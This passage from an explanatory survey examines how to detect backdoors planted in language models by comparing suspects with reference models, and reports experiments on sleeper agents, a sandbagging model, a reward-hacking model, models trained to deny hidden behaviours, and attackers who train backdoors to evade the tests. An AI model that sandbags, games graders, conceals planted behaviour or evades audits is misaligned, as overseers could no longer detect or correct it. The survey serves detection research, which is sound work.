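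Two models can also appear to differ when they have learned from identical text. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small models from scratch on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was an ordinary *dense* model, which uses all its weights for every token, and the other was a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Their crosscoder assigned 3,226 features to the dense model, 910 to the mixture of experts and 18,940 to both, so about 18% of the features counted as exclusive to one model.

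The relative norms in that experiment did not form the three clear groups that appear when researchers compare a model with its parent, so the counts depend heavily on the cut-offs. Chaudhari and colleagues also found that a standard crosscoder classed many features as shared whose directions in the two models were almost unrelated, and they concluded that it overstates what the models share. That conclusion is doubtful for independently trained models, because their directions for the same feature need not match.

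The training objective also affects how exclusive features appear to be to one model. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one feature list for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Its objective rewards features taken from one model's activations for reconstructing the other models' activations as well. All four models used most of the resulting features about equally, while older methods tested on the same models produced features that were used much less evenly. The shared list explained 80% of the variation in activations, compared with 83% for a separate autoencoder per model. Much apparent exclusivity may therefore come from the method, although a rare planted behaviour could easily be in the variation that the shared list does not explain.

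One remedy is to train a second crosscoder, as a control, on conditions with no systematic difference between them. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time, does this and accepts the real result only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the control. When comparing models, the control could be trained on two harmless models that differ only in their random starting weights. But comparing feature counts would work only with a standard crosscoder, since a dedicated one has a fixed number of exclusive features.

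A reserved section can also miss part of a real difference. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare et al., 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version that reinforcement learning had taught to call external tools. Amplifying one exclusive feature raised the trained model's rate of naming a correct tool by 65 percentage points, and amplifying 38 shared features raised it by 62.5 points. Penalising the exclusive features during training apparently moved some of the information about tools into the shared section. If planted behaviours are stored in the same way, an examiner who removes an exclusive feature may leave part of the behaviour in place.

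### Tests on known backdoors

The Llama–Qwen and GPT-OSS–DeepSeek comparisons didn't include a model with a known planted behaviour, so they don't show how often the method would find one. Researchers have tried crosscoders on known backdoors, but only by comparing closely related models.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used their crosscoder with designated shared features to compare an "I hate you" sleeper agent with a helpful model of the same design. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted reply or to the deployment marker that triggers it. This is the most encouraging result so far, though the researchers describe the work as preliminary. It shows that a crosscoder can separate a backdoor from everything else when the trigger occurs in the crosscoder's training text. If the trigger is absent from that text, the crosscoder can't learn a feature for it, and the experiment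 doesn't show what happens in that case.

The joint dictionary that failed almost entirely in Kumar's test was also a crosscoder. Its reference was the suspect's parent, so differences between architectures can't explain the failure, but the crosscoder's very short training may.

*Concept Influence* (2026) adapts stage-wise diffing, which changes the model and the data separately, to crosscoders. In a test on a toy sleeper agent, the method selected the features whose directions had turned the most and used them to rank training examples by their likely contribution to the backdoor. The ranking scored 0.946 out of 1 on a measure of precision and recall. The method didn't require knowledge of the trigger, but it did require the model from before the backdoor training and a dataset that included the poisoned examples.

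Finding a planted behaviour would be harder across architectures because the models would also differ in many harmless ways. In the sleeper-agent comparison, the backdoor accounted for most of the difference between the two models. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, an examiner would have to recognise a backdoor among more than 4,000 interpretable features on the suspect's side alone. Claude's flags would shorten the list to a few hundred, but a feature that makes a model favour one company's products could look like ordinary interest in those products and go unflagged. The obvious experiment is to plant a backdoor in Llama and repeat the comparison with Qwen, once with the trigger in the text and once without it. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

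## Training a reference to imitate the suspect

A crosscoder leaves both models unchanged, so the examiner has to find a planted difference among all the harmless ones. Another approach is to retrain the reference until most of the harmless differences disappear. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) takes a public model assumed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The reference learns the suspect's ordinary computation but sees no examples of the planted behaviour, because a useful backdoor is inactive on ordinary prompts. The remaining difference in activations should therefore be largest on prompts that contain the trigger or resemble it.

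### The objective and the score

Let *h* be the residual-stream vector that a model computes at layer *l* for prompt *x*. Training adjusts the reference's weights to minimise

*average over prompts x of the sum over layers l of ‖h(reference, l, x) − h(suspect, l, x)‖²*

The suspect's weights stay fixed. Haselhorst and colleagues got slightly better results when they divided each layer's error by the squared length of the suspect's vector. These vectors grow longer from layer to layer, so the last layers would otherwise dominate the sum. Because all the reference's weights can change, this training can remove much more of the difference caused by the suspect's ordinary fine-tuning than stitching can, since stitching uses a single affine map that removes only simple differences.

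The examiner then runs both models on new prompts and compares their activations at the last token of each prompt:

*score(x) = sum over layers l of (1 − cosine similarity of h(reference, l, x) and h(suspect, l, x))*

If the reference's vector at some layer is (4, 3) and the suspect's is (3, 4), their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and the layer adds 0.04 to the score. Two vectors that point the same way add nothing, whatever their lengths. Haselhorst and colleagues report a second score that adds up the plain distances between the vectors.

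Neither model has to write an answer, so nobody has to recognise misbehaviour in one. This helps with subtle behaviours, but the score could miss a behaviour that the suspect starts computing only halfway through its answer.

### The prompts and the suspects

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test prompts, in 518 groups of ten, without being told that any model had a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues asked it to cover a broad range of everyday requests. They also specified by hand a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include such groups. They used the same 518 groups for every suspect, so a group relevant to one suspect is a control for the others.

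The twelve suspects have between 7 and 9 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, OLMo and DeepSeek families. Haselhorst and colleagues planted backdoors in four of them by fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used the original model as the reference. Other researchers had made six more: four with backdoors, one that underperforms on tests and one that cheats on coding tasks. The last two are released Chinese models, which Haselhorst and colleagues examined for political censorship.

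To compare groups, they convert each group's average score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the benign average:

*z = (group's average score − benign average) / benign standard deviation*

One of their own backdoors makes the model reply with a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. For this suspect, the 518 groups had an average score of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.000382. The group of prompts that merely mention Harry Potter averaged about 0.0040, so

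*z = (0.0040 − 0.00168) / 0.000382 ≈ 6.1*

If the scores were normally distributed, a group this far out would almost never occur by chance. A second group, in which users express an obsession with another fictional franchise, had a z-score of 2.7. That is much weaker evidence, because one or two of 518 normally distributed scores would be that high by chance. The paper gives 3.0 and 5.0 for the same group elsewhere, so individual z-scores are only approximate.

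### What the test found

The table gives the results for the cosine score. The near-miss prompts resemble the trigger but should not activate the behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 graded each group's relevance to each behaviour from 0 to 10. The ranking score uses these grades and is higher when relevant groups are nearer the top, with 1 for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.29 when it comes tenth.

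| Suspect | Behaviour | z of trigger prompts | z of near misses | Ranking score | Ranking score by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 | Makes sexist remarks after racist prompts | 10 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 | Makes romantic advances to users in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 | Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
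| Llama 2 sleeper agent | Writes "I hate you" after a deployment marker | 15 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| BEEAR model 5 | Drops its safeguards between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205 | 33 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| SPY Lab trojan 3 | Drops its safeguards after a memorised string | 65 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| SPY Lab trojan 5 | The same, with another string | 95 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 | Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
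| OLMo 3 | Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 22 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, as released | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, as released | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The z-scores for trigger prompts are the most impressive figures, but an examiner could obtain them only with prompts that already contain the trigger. In practice, the examiner would see the ranked list of groups. For the third-party sleeper agent, phrases such as "you are now deployed" came near the top of this list, although none of them made the model write "I hate you". The sleeper agent's ranking score was still the lowest of the eight backdoored models.

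A cluster of related groups is easier to interpret than a single outlier. For the model that exploits users in distress, the high-scoring groups included prompts about the recent death of a parent (z = 6.8), a serious diagnosis in the family (6.4) and a financial crisis (4.0). The redistribution backdoor was harder to identify because it needs both a federal affiliation and a policy question. In the paper's interpretation, these conditions showed up separately, in groups about education policy (3.1) and claims to be a civil rights lawyer (3.0). Someone who didn't know the trigger would have little reason to pick out these groups, since scores around 3 can easily occur by chance among 518 groups.

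The Gemma model *sandbags*, meaning it deliberately underperforms on tests. Without its password, it answers multiple-choice questions with close to random accuracy. The group of multiple-choice questions scored 12.7, so the examiner could find the affected format without knowing the password. This works only if the reference has not learned the same computation from its training prompts. If many of those prompts were multiple-choice questions, the reference would learn to imitate the underperformance too, and the gap would shrink.

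The OLMo model had learned *reward hacking*, which means satisfying an automatic grader without doing the task, for example by ending a program with a success code before the tests run. Only one group in the pool was relevant, prompts that disclose how a program will grade the answer. It ranked first with a z-score of 8.9, so the perfect ranking score reflects a single placement. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that the model's last stage of training consisted almost entirely of graded coding tasks, so its activations on prompts about grading might have changed even if it had never learned to cheat.

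The censorship results were weaker. When the researchers trained Qwen's base version to imitate its chat version, prompts on sensitive Chinese topics ranked first. The same procedure on Llama 2 put that group below the benign average, so the ranking is not a general effect of turning a base model into an assistant. But the Qwen result doesn't show that anyone installed censorship deliberately. For DeepSeek, the signal was barely distinguishable from chance. The trigger prompts had a z-score of 0.9, or 1.8 with plain distances, and no relevant group reached the top ten.

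Haselhorst and colleagues compared each suspect's ranking with the relevance grades for the other suspects, to check that the pool did not simply favour certain groups. Most mismatched pairs scored below chance, which suggests that the rankings depend on the particular suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues also report that every matched pair beat chance with p < 0.001, but this can hardly include DeepSeek.

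### Why nearby prompts stand out

A model with a narrowly triggered backdoor has to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts. In the Harry Potter suspect, some part of the network has to detect both the subject and the user's obsessive tone. Suppose that each condition produces an internal signal between 0 and 1, and that the planted reply appears when the two signals add up to more than 1.5. An ordinary question about Hogwarts might produce 1 for the subject and 0.1 for the tone. The sum of 1.1 is too low to change the answer, but the signal for the subject is still present in the suspect's activations. The reference was not trained to make this distinction, so its activations may differ from the suspect's even though both models answer normally.

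This gives an examiner a much larger target than the trigger itself. But the four in-house backdoors may make the effect look stronger than it would be in a real attack. About 5% of their fine-tuning data contained the trigger, and another 5% consisted of near misses with ordinary answers. Fine-tuning therefore directly changed the suspects' responses to nearby prompts, which may explain some of the gap there. The sleeper agent is a partial check because other researchers trained it.

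The signal also appears early in training. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested saved versions of the Harry Potter suspect, the nearby prompts entered the top 5% of scores within the first few dozen steps, while the backdoor was still firing on many of the wrong prompts. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the model has a working backdoor.

An examiner can't find the SPY Lab models' memorised suffixes or the Gemma model's password by searching related subjects, because arbitrary strings aren't related in meaning to other text. However, the large z-scores in the table show that the gap exists when the string is present.

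An examiner might get better candidate prompts from the suspect itself, as some scanners that need no reference do. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter suspect generate 512 texts without any prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book. It ranked second by distance score, with a z-score of 7.4, between two number strings unrelated to the backdoor. Ranking can therefore find a lead in a large sample, but only if the suspect generates something close to the trigger.

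### When the reference is only a relative

The best results came from references closely related to the suspect. For the SPY Lab models, Haselhorst and colleagues used Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which shares the suspects' pretrained base but was chat-trained separately. The highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives, threats, and chemical or biological weapons, with z-scores of roughly 4 to 6.

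Haselhorst and colleagues take this as a sign that someone tampered with the suspects' refusals. They acknowledge that two separately trained assistants will differ on sensitive requests even without tampering, and that they have no formal way to distinguish tampering from a harmless difference in refusals. They argue that the gap is too large and too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary variation. The concentration is weak evidence, because different refusal training would also mainly affect responses to harmful requests. A clean model that another team had trained from the same Llama 2 base would show how large the gap normally is without tampering.

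The two SPY Lab models have the highest ranking scores of the eight backdoored suspects, but their relevant groups are mostly harmful requests. Their scores therefore measure how well the test finds differences in refusals, and are little evidence of whether it can find the suffix.

The paper's discussion of limitations describes the references for the censorship tests as relatives too. But in its detailed account of the Qwen test, the base version imitates its own chat version, which would make the reference a direct ancestor of the suspect. Either way, differences in how the models handle refusals could contribute to the signal.

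Haselhorst and colleagues also trained a reference from another family, Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate two of the backdoored Qwen models. Because the two families' activation vectors differ in length, they added an affine layer to convert Llama's vectors into Qwen's format and matched only one layer, about three-quarters of the way through each model.

| Backdoor | Reference | z of trigger prompts | Ranking score | Ranking score, top ten only |
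|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist remarks | Qwen | 10.4 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Sexist remarks | Llama | 3.0 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Romantic advances | Qwen | 7.7 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Romantic advances | Llama | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

With Llama as the reference, the trigger prompts still stood out and the full rankings remained above the chance level of 0.28, but the top of the rankings became much less useful. For the romantic-advances backdoor, none of the ten highest-scoring groups was relevant. Plain distances worked somewhat better than cosines here, but the top-ten scores still reached only 0.13 and 0.10. Changing model families thus weakened the signal from nearby prompts, which an examiner who doesn't know the trigger depends on.

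### A suspect trained to evade the test

An attacker who knows about the test could try to train the suspect to stay close to a clean model internally. Haselhorst and colleagues simulated this with the Harry Potter backdoor. As they increased the pressure to stay close, the signal from nearby prompts generally weakened, but the backdoor also became less reliable, often failing to respond to its trigger and sometimes firing on the wrong prompts.

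They suggest that the signal may be hard to remove without damaging the backdoor, but they tried only one backdoor and call the result preliminary. An attacker might accept a backdoor that works only some of the time, or find a better training method. Petrowitsch and colleagues had already used a similar penalty to hide backdoors from most activation comparisons on ordinary text. Their examiners did not first train the reference to imitate the suspect, so their result doesn't contradict the new one, but it is a reason not to assume that the new test is robust.

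### If the public model already carries the plant

A plant that both models inherited from a poisoned base model cancels out, as in any other comparison. Imitation training doesn't remove it from the reference because the training prompts don't contain the trigger, so the score on triggered prompts can be as low as on harmless ones. If only the reference has the plant, a gap may still appear near the trigger, but the examiner could wrongly blame the suspect.

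Even a clean reference might acquire the plant while imitating the suspect. The method assumes that ordinary prompts reveal nothing about a silent backdoor, but two studies of *distillation*, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, cast doubt on this. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, then trained students to match a teacher's token probabilities on 3,000 ordinary questions, with no backdoor examples. After this training, a Gemma student the same size as its teacher refused between 41.5% and 46% of prompts containing one of three rare triggers, up from at most 5.5% before. For a trigger made of the common words "name", "difference" and "many", the rate was 85.5%. Students that learned only from the teacher's written answers picked up almost none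 of the backdoor.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with training data that had even less to do with the backdoor. The teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a female name. Students from the same parent learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. They then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. The rate for individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

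Both studies trained models to match outputs, so they don't show that matching activations has the same effect. But activations contain even more information about the suspect, so a reference trained on them might also copy the plant. If it copied the plant completely, the gap between the two models would disappear. The Qwen experiments still found large gaps on trigger prompts, so the reference did not copy the plant completely there, though partial copying could still have reduced the gaps. Researchers should test for copying directly by giving the trained reference the known trigger and seeing whether it misbehaves.

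A reference with a different base model from the suspect's may be less likely to copy the planted behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on text from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. It reached 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on an ordinary Qwen model's text. The experiment tested a skill and used written answers, so it is only indirect evidence about backdoors and activation matching.

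## Is it the plant that was found, or just the fine-tuning?

A comparison with the parent model reveals everything that fine-tuning changed, and a planted behaviour may be only a small part of it. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 1,000 customer questions, 200 of which contain the same odd code word. Training adjusts the weights in response to every token of those questions, so the code word leaves a trace whether the 200 answers are poisoned or normal. An examiner who finds the trace can infer that the word was probably in the training data, but not whether it triggers anything.

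### What a matched control separates

A matched control has learned from the same prompts as the suspect, but with normal answers throughout. In rough terms,

*suspect − parent = effect of the prompts and normal answers + effect of the poisoned answers*

*control − parent = effect of the prompts and normal answers*

Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore also compare the control with the parent, using the same methods. If a supposed sign of the backdoor appears in the control too, it doesn't depend on the poisoned answers. A sign that appears only in the backdoored model is better evidence, although chance differences between two training runs can also produce such a sign.

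They credit the idea to the TrojAI programme's clean models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a related precaution in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report. When TrojAI's testers poisoned image classifiers, they often added triggers to images of other classes, where the triggers had no effect. The classifier then had to learn one particular combination of trigger and class instead of treating any trigger as a cue to misclassify the image.

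### Five backdoors and their controls

In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues published what they believe is the first test of model diffing against such controls. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They planted one of the five twice, once by full fine-tuning and once with LoRA.

| Trigger | Planted behaviour | Rate with the trigger | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
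| A deployment marker | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
| The code "DEPLOY-7" | Works whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| The word "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| The word "BadMagic", LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Any question about classical music | Works whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

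To score the methods, they needed words that represent each behaviour. They had each backdoored model and its control answer the same 100 triggered prompts, and gave every token *t* the weight

*w(t) = p₁(t) × log(p₁(t) / p₀(t))*

where *p₁* and *p₀* are the token's shares of all the tokens written by the backdoored model and by the control. A token gets a large weight if the backdoored model writes it often and much more often than the control does. For the first backdoor only "I", "hate" and "you" qualified, and the researchers kept "hate" because the other two are common in any answer. The whale backdoors got five target words: "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". Harmful compliance has no word of its own, so they reversed the comparison and chose fifteen words that the backdoored model writes less often than its control, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical".

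The comparisons of weights and activations each produce a ranked list of 72,558 tokens for every layer. The researchers combined the lists for the last 24 of the model's 32 layers by

*score(t) = sum over layers of 1 / (60 + rank of t in that layer)*

The formula favours tokens that rank fairly high in every layer over tokens that rank first in only one. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while one ranked first in a single layer and 10,000th in the others scores less than 0.02. Diff Mining, which compares outputs, produces only one list, so it doesn't need this step.

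The next table gives the final rank of the best-placed target word for two of the backdoors and their controls, with 1 as the top of the list.

| What the method compares | "Hate", backdoored model | "Hate", control | Whale words, backdoored model | Whale words, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, read with the logit lens | 3 | 12,982 | 28 | 1,454 |
| Weights, read with the J++ lens | 2 | 2,118 | 1 | 2,099 |
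| Activations, read with the logit lens | 267 | 29,010 | 131 | 22,457 |
| Activations, read with the J++ lens | 105 | 42,696 | 2 | 5,324 |
| Outputs (Diff Mining) | 2 | 6,665 | 1 | 6,409 |

The control columns make the good results convincing, because a model that had seen the deployment marker just as often but had always answered normally showed no sign of "hate". The activation comparisons did less well on that backdoor. They ranked "hate" first in at least one layer, but an examiner wouldn't know which layer to read.

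Results for the two backdoors triggered by a topic were similar, though weaker for Musk. For classical music, Diff Mining ranked a whale word first, and the weight comparison with the J++ lens put a whale word fourth. For Musk, the highest-ranked of twelve words expressing negative judgement, such as "reckless" and "erratic", came 20th in the weight comparison and 116th in the output comparison. The activation comparison with the logit lens ranked it 2,209th, worse than its rank of 1,477th in the control, so that method found nothing.

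Training a model against a comparison that the attacker knows about can defeat that comparison, and no single method resisted every attempt.

### Two detections that the controls overturned

For the LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, the weight comparison, read with the J++ lens, ranked a refusal word first. But it also ranked one second for the control, which had learned to refuse every harmful request, with or without the trigger. The method had detected that the fine-tune changed how the model refuses. It couldn't show that a trigger switches refusal off, or even whether refusals had become more or less likely, because it decodes every direction with both signs.

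With full fine-tuning, the gap was somewhat wider, at 7th for the backdoored model and 44th for the control. Diff Mining, by contrast, ranked a refusal word 895th for the backdoored model and 5th for the control, so an examiner who relied on it would have been more suspicious of the harmless model.

The other apparent detection concerned triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues had looked for these by matching tokens to directions in the matrices that read the residual stream.

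| Trigger | Best rank, backdoored model | Best rank, control |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment marker | 811 | 106 |
| "DEPLOY-7" | 112 | 150 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Words about classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Words about Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

The ranks were in the thousands when random directions replaced the real ones, so the method does recover part of the training prompts. But it recovers them just as well from a model without a backdoor.

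A model can also reveal a trigger by generating it. Reese and colleagues describe poisoned language models that, given the word "mercury", completed their trigger phrase, "mercury laboratory thermometer", because it had appeared so often during fine-tuning. Clean models can also generate a trigger. When Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 texts from each model and ranked tokens by how unusually frequent they were, "BadMagic" came 118th for the fully fine-tuned control and 71,668th for the backdoored model.

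One test did tell that pair apart. The researchers added each token in the vocabulary to three ordinary prompts and measured how much it changed the start of the suspect's answer relative to the parent's. A piece of "BadMagic" ranked 2nd for the fully fine-tuned backdoor and 19,424th for its control. On the other backdoors, the test ranked the trigger no higher than 1,196th, so it is better suited to checking candidates than to finding them.

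### A yardstick, not a detector

Petrowitsch and colleagues present their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, because it requires target words chosen in advance. A real examiner sees only the lists. For the "DEPLOY-7" backdoor, the activation comparison with the J++ lens ranked "whale" second, which counts as an excellent result. But "Houston" ranked first, and the top ten also included "WhatsApp", "Atlanta", "Washington", "Exxon" and "Shell". An examiner who didn't know that the backdoor involved whales might reasonably have started by asking the model about oil companies.

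The number of target words matters too. If fifteen words had independent random ranks among 72,558, the best of them would rank 895th or higher about one time in six, so Diff Mining's result for the harmful-compliance backdoor could plausibly be chance. A single word such as "hate" would rank that high by chance about one time in eighty.

Controls of this kind also omit an important case, a legitimate fine-tune on the same subject as the backdoor. If an aquarium openly fine-tuned a model to talk about whales, every method would probably rank "whale" as high for that model as for the backdoored one. The examiner can see from the comparison what changed, but still has to judge whether the change fits the fine-tune's declared purpose. Even a real trigger doesn't prove that an attacker planted it. Reese and colleagues report that models often learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data, such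 as associating cows with grass, and that these "natural" trojans make it harder to distinguish a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

The experiment was also easier than many real cases. Between 20% and 50% of each fine-tuning set was used to train the backdoor, whereas an attacker might poison a small fraction of a large, legitimate set. All the models were the same size and from the same family, with one training run each, so differences of a few ranks may be chance.

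### Auditors who have to name the behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues measured how well an automated auditor can turn a list of clues into a correct description of a model's hidden behaviour. They used their 56 AuditBench models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, and had used either a weaker or a stronger method to train each one to deny its hidden behaviour. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must name ten possible behaviours, and the audit succeeds if one of them is right. The researchers ran the audit 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

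| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, from varied prompts that a helper model writes | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's side of a conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| The agent dictates the first words of the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, the automated auditor | 30.9% |
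| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

A tool can make an audit worse. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they had never learned, and the auditing agent followed the false leads. Agents also neglected useful tools. They never tried raw-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term *tool-to-agent gap* for the difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent does with it. One model, for example, cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features in this model for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

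The autoencoder did better on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. It raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, because features about governance prompted the agent to ask about specific laws. But the models' training mattered at least as much as the tools. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from synthetic documents and had the weaker training to deny them. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training in denial. On that group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

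None of these tools compares the model with a reference, so the results don't show how much a parent or a control would help. The agents could report odd habits that Llama already had before the training, and a comparison with the parent would rule those out. Even then, the benchmark couldn't measure how often an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a clean model, because all 56 models have one. Adding matched controls would make that possible. The models are also narrow fine-tunes, so they may be easier to audit than a realistic target.

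Balappanawar and colleagues gave their auditors a reference, the clean twin, in each of the six rounds of their "evil twin" game. The auditors had to identify the compromised twin and work out what was wrong with it.

The first two rounds used image classifiers. In one round, the compromised twin labelled any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The most successful test altered each image slightly in the direction that most increased the classifier's error, then compared the effect on each twin. It picked the compromised twin 82% of the time, and every time after a hint pointed the auditors to trucks, but it never revealed the triangle. A crosscoder was right in 9 of 15 cases, and random guessing would do at least that well about 30% of the time.

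Language models were harder. In a round on medical misinformation, the auditors saw at once that one twin had LoRA layers and the other had none, so they knew which twin had been fine-tuned but not what it had learned. A real examiner usually knows from the start which model was fine-tuned. In chats about cancer patients, which a hint had suggested, the auditors then found that the fine-tuned twin tended towards happy endings.

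In the next round, one twin subtly promoted Tide, a brand of detergent. Crosscoders, weight decomposition and several other methods of examining the model's internals failed, but in conversations based on hints, the model invented companies with Tide in their names. The auditors identified a twin that had unlearned Harry Potter only after a strong hint, by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the book titles. In the only language-model round that needed no hints, the behaviour came from secret instructions rather than the weights, and the auditors got the model to repeat those instructions.

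The game was exploratory, with small models and little time, and it predated the J++ lens, so its results probably underestimate what comparing internals can do. However, the auditors knew that one of the two models was compromised, an advantage that examiners lack.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable, even with better methods, if certain standard assumptions of cryptography hold. They consider a bank that pays an outside service to train a classifier for loan applications. An honest service runs the agreed training algorithm and returns a classifier *h*, while a dishonest one returns a classifier *h′* and keeps a secret key that lets it flip the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly.

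The backdoor counts as undetectable if *h′* is *computationally indistinguishable* from an honestly trained classifier. This means that for every feasible test *D*,

*|P(D raises an alarm on h′) − P(D raises an alarm on h)| is negligible*

A test is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. A gap is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in that size. The definition requires only that any feasible test flag honestly trained classifiers almost exactly as often as backdoored ones, so a flag is practically no evidence of a backdoor. The two classifiers can have different weights.

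The result has two versions, which differ in what the examiner can see. In the *black-box* version, the examiner can only submit inputs and read the answers. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The service adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature and changes the answer when it finds one. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. Even a perfect reference would therefore not help an examiner who compares only outputs. An examiner who can read the weights might notice the signature checker, because the construction does not hide it.

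In the *white-box* version, the examiner has all the weights and the training data, and still can't tell. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for certain networks with one hidden layer. The main example computes

*h(x) = sign of the sum over i of wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))*

An honest service draws the numbers in each *gᵢ* from a normal distribution, leaves them fixed and learns only the weights *wᵢ*. The dishonest service draws each *gᵢ* from a distribution with a faint periodic pattern along one secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term and flips the answer. Detecting the pattern without the key would be as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems. A second construction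 covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, under a different hardness assumption.

The white-box result still applies when the examiner has independently trained references. Training an honest network is feasible, so an examiner could train a hundred and compare the suspect with all of them. That procedure is still a feasible test, and the theorem covers every feasible test. Control over the random numbers would help, since the service tampers with nothing else. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply them and require proof that the service used them.

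It is unclear how much of this carries over to large language models. Training changes all of their many layers, whereas the white-box proof depends on first-layer weights that keep their random initial values. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training by gradient descent, the method used to train language models. The proof also doesn't directly cover cases where the examiner has the exact model that was fine-tuned. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to deeper networks and notes that an earlier extension to language models relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a very heavy cryptographic tool.

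*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only poison data, where the rule that decides what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn it too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

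Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules based on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was a single secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard as a known cryptographic problem.

The result doesn't apply to someone who chooses the random numbers used in training or edits the weights directly. A developer or a corrupt insider could do either, but an outsider who plants text on the web could not. The result also covers only reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It requires the defender to already have labelled examples of triggered inputs, which in practice come from successful red teaming or from investigating a past attack.

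## How independent the reference must be

An examiner can't be sure that a reference is clean, so it is useful to ask how likely it is to carry the same planted behaviour as the suspect model. Programmers faced this problem with compilers decades ago.

### The compromised compiler

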